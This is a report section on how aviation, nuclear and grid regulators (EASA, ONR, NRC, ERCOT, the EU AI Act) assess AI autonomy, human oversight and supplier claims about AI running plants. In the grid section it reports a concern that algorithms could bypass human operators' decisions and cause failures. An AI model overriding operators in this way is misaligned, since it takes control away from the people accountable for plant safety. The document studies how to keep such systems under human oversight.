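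- **Level 0:** AI collects and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2:** AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply them to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance on level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or not present at all. These are proposals and drafts, so they indicate what EASA is likely to require but do not authorise an airline to let AI decide on maintenance.

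The applicant would have to show that the system performs its intended function within stated limits, including in abnormal and rare situations. EASA also asks about the data used to develop the model and how the applicant will detect declining performance. It does not consider having a person "in the loop" sufficient, and asks whether that person can realistically do what is expected of them.

EASA says an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its results. If they rely on the results in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, if a tool flags worn parts and an engineer examines only those parts, he is still relying on the tool to be right about every part it passed as sound, so it should need qualification.

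Under existing European rules, authorised maintenance staff must certify the work before an aircraft returns to service. EASA's paper recommends that authorities ask applicants who is responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not answer the question.

### Nuclear power

In the United Kingdom, a nuclear operator must show that it has reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states that the operator remains legally accountable even if a contractor supplies and helps to oversee the AI.

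ONR held workshops with nuclear companies to test how this might work in practice for two uses of AI, reading X-ray images of welds and sorting radioactive waste. The participants drafted mock safety arguments with three claims: the requirements are clear enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will keep meeting them. They found no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with the existing rules. This finding comes from discussions and is not a formal regulatory position. It also concerns models that perform one task and do not learn while in use, so it is only weak evidence about agents that choose among many actions.

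ONR summarises research that has so far found no suitable way to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but that concludes AI can work in many nuclear applications when combined with other technology. Adelard recommends that regulators develop and test their methods on systems with no more than "limited control" before moving to full autonomy. ONR expects operators to assess which changes after approval require new validation. Moving an AI system to a different use always requires a new assessment.

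The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined its own regulations and more than 500 guides. The NRC reports that its assessment, published in October 2024, found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clarification. Nuclear Engineering International describes a few of the gaps. For example, if a plant runs autonomously, guidance on keeping control rooms fit for people may need to focus on protecting equipment. The assessment's finding does not mean that the NRC has approved any particular use of AI.

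The terms used in and about these documents can mislead readers. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website. NRC's *Super Intelligence* says the new term refers to the same technologies, so a page about "super intelligence" in a power station may describe an ordinary prediction model. MeriTalk said a 2024 paper by the American, British and Canadian regulators offered "potential requirements", but CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) say in the paper's disclaimer that it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.

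Regulators and companies from several countries also discussed AI that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear plant. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* records their conclusion that explaining the AI's output is not enough when the safety stakes are high. An explanation can help an operator spot a mistake, but it does not stop a failing pump. The participants also concluded that plants still need several independent layers of protection.

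### Electricity grids and the EU dates

Grid operators describe a more limited role for AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, proposes systems that give its operators real-time insights and recommendations but leave the decisions to them. The paper argues for the technology but sets no standard of evidence for it. Utility Dive reports a concern that algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the failures they are meant to prevent. A recommendation is close to a command if an operator has only ten seconds to accept it, even when the system has no control authority.

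The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A plant that gives an agent new permissions before these duties apply still has to comply with existing safety law.

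### Agents with control of a plant

There is little public evidence about AI that controls nuclear plants. ONR found only limited examples of AI in use at nuclear sites, especially in support of safety-related functions. An international pilot listed by NEA (2025) considered AI "defining plant maintenance autonomously", but it covered governance and human oversight, not results from a working plant.

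CISA notes that some modern controllers run small AI models that balance loads or help keep a process in a safe state. The record of these models is weak evidence about how agents built on language models would perform, because each small model does one fixed job and engineers can set hard limits on it.

Suppliers' claims need particular care. A supplier might announce that its AI ran a plant for 30 days without an emergency shutdown. If the plant averages one such shutdown a year under ordinary control, it had a 92 per cent chance of going 30 days without one anyway. A buyer should ask how the plant performed under ordinary control in similar conditions, how often the safety system acted, and how often operators overruled the AI. If operators overruled it 40 times in the 30 days, the trial shows that the AI and its operators can run the plant together, but not that the AI can run it alone.
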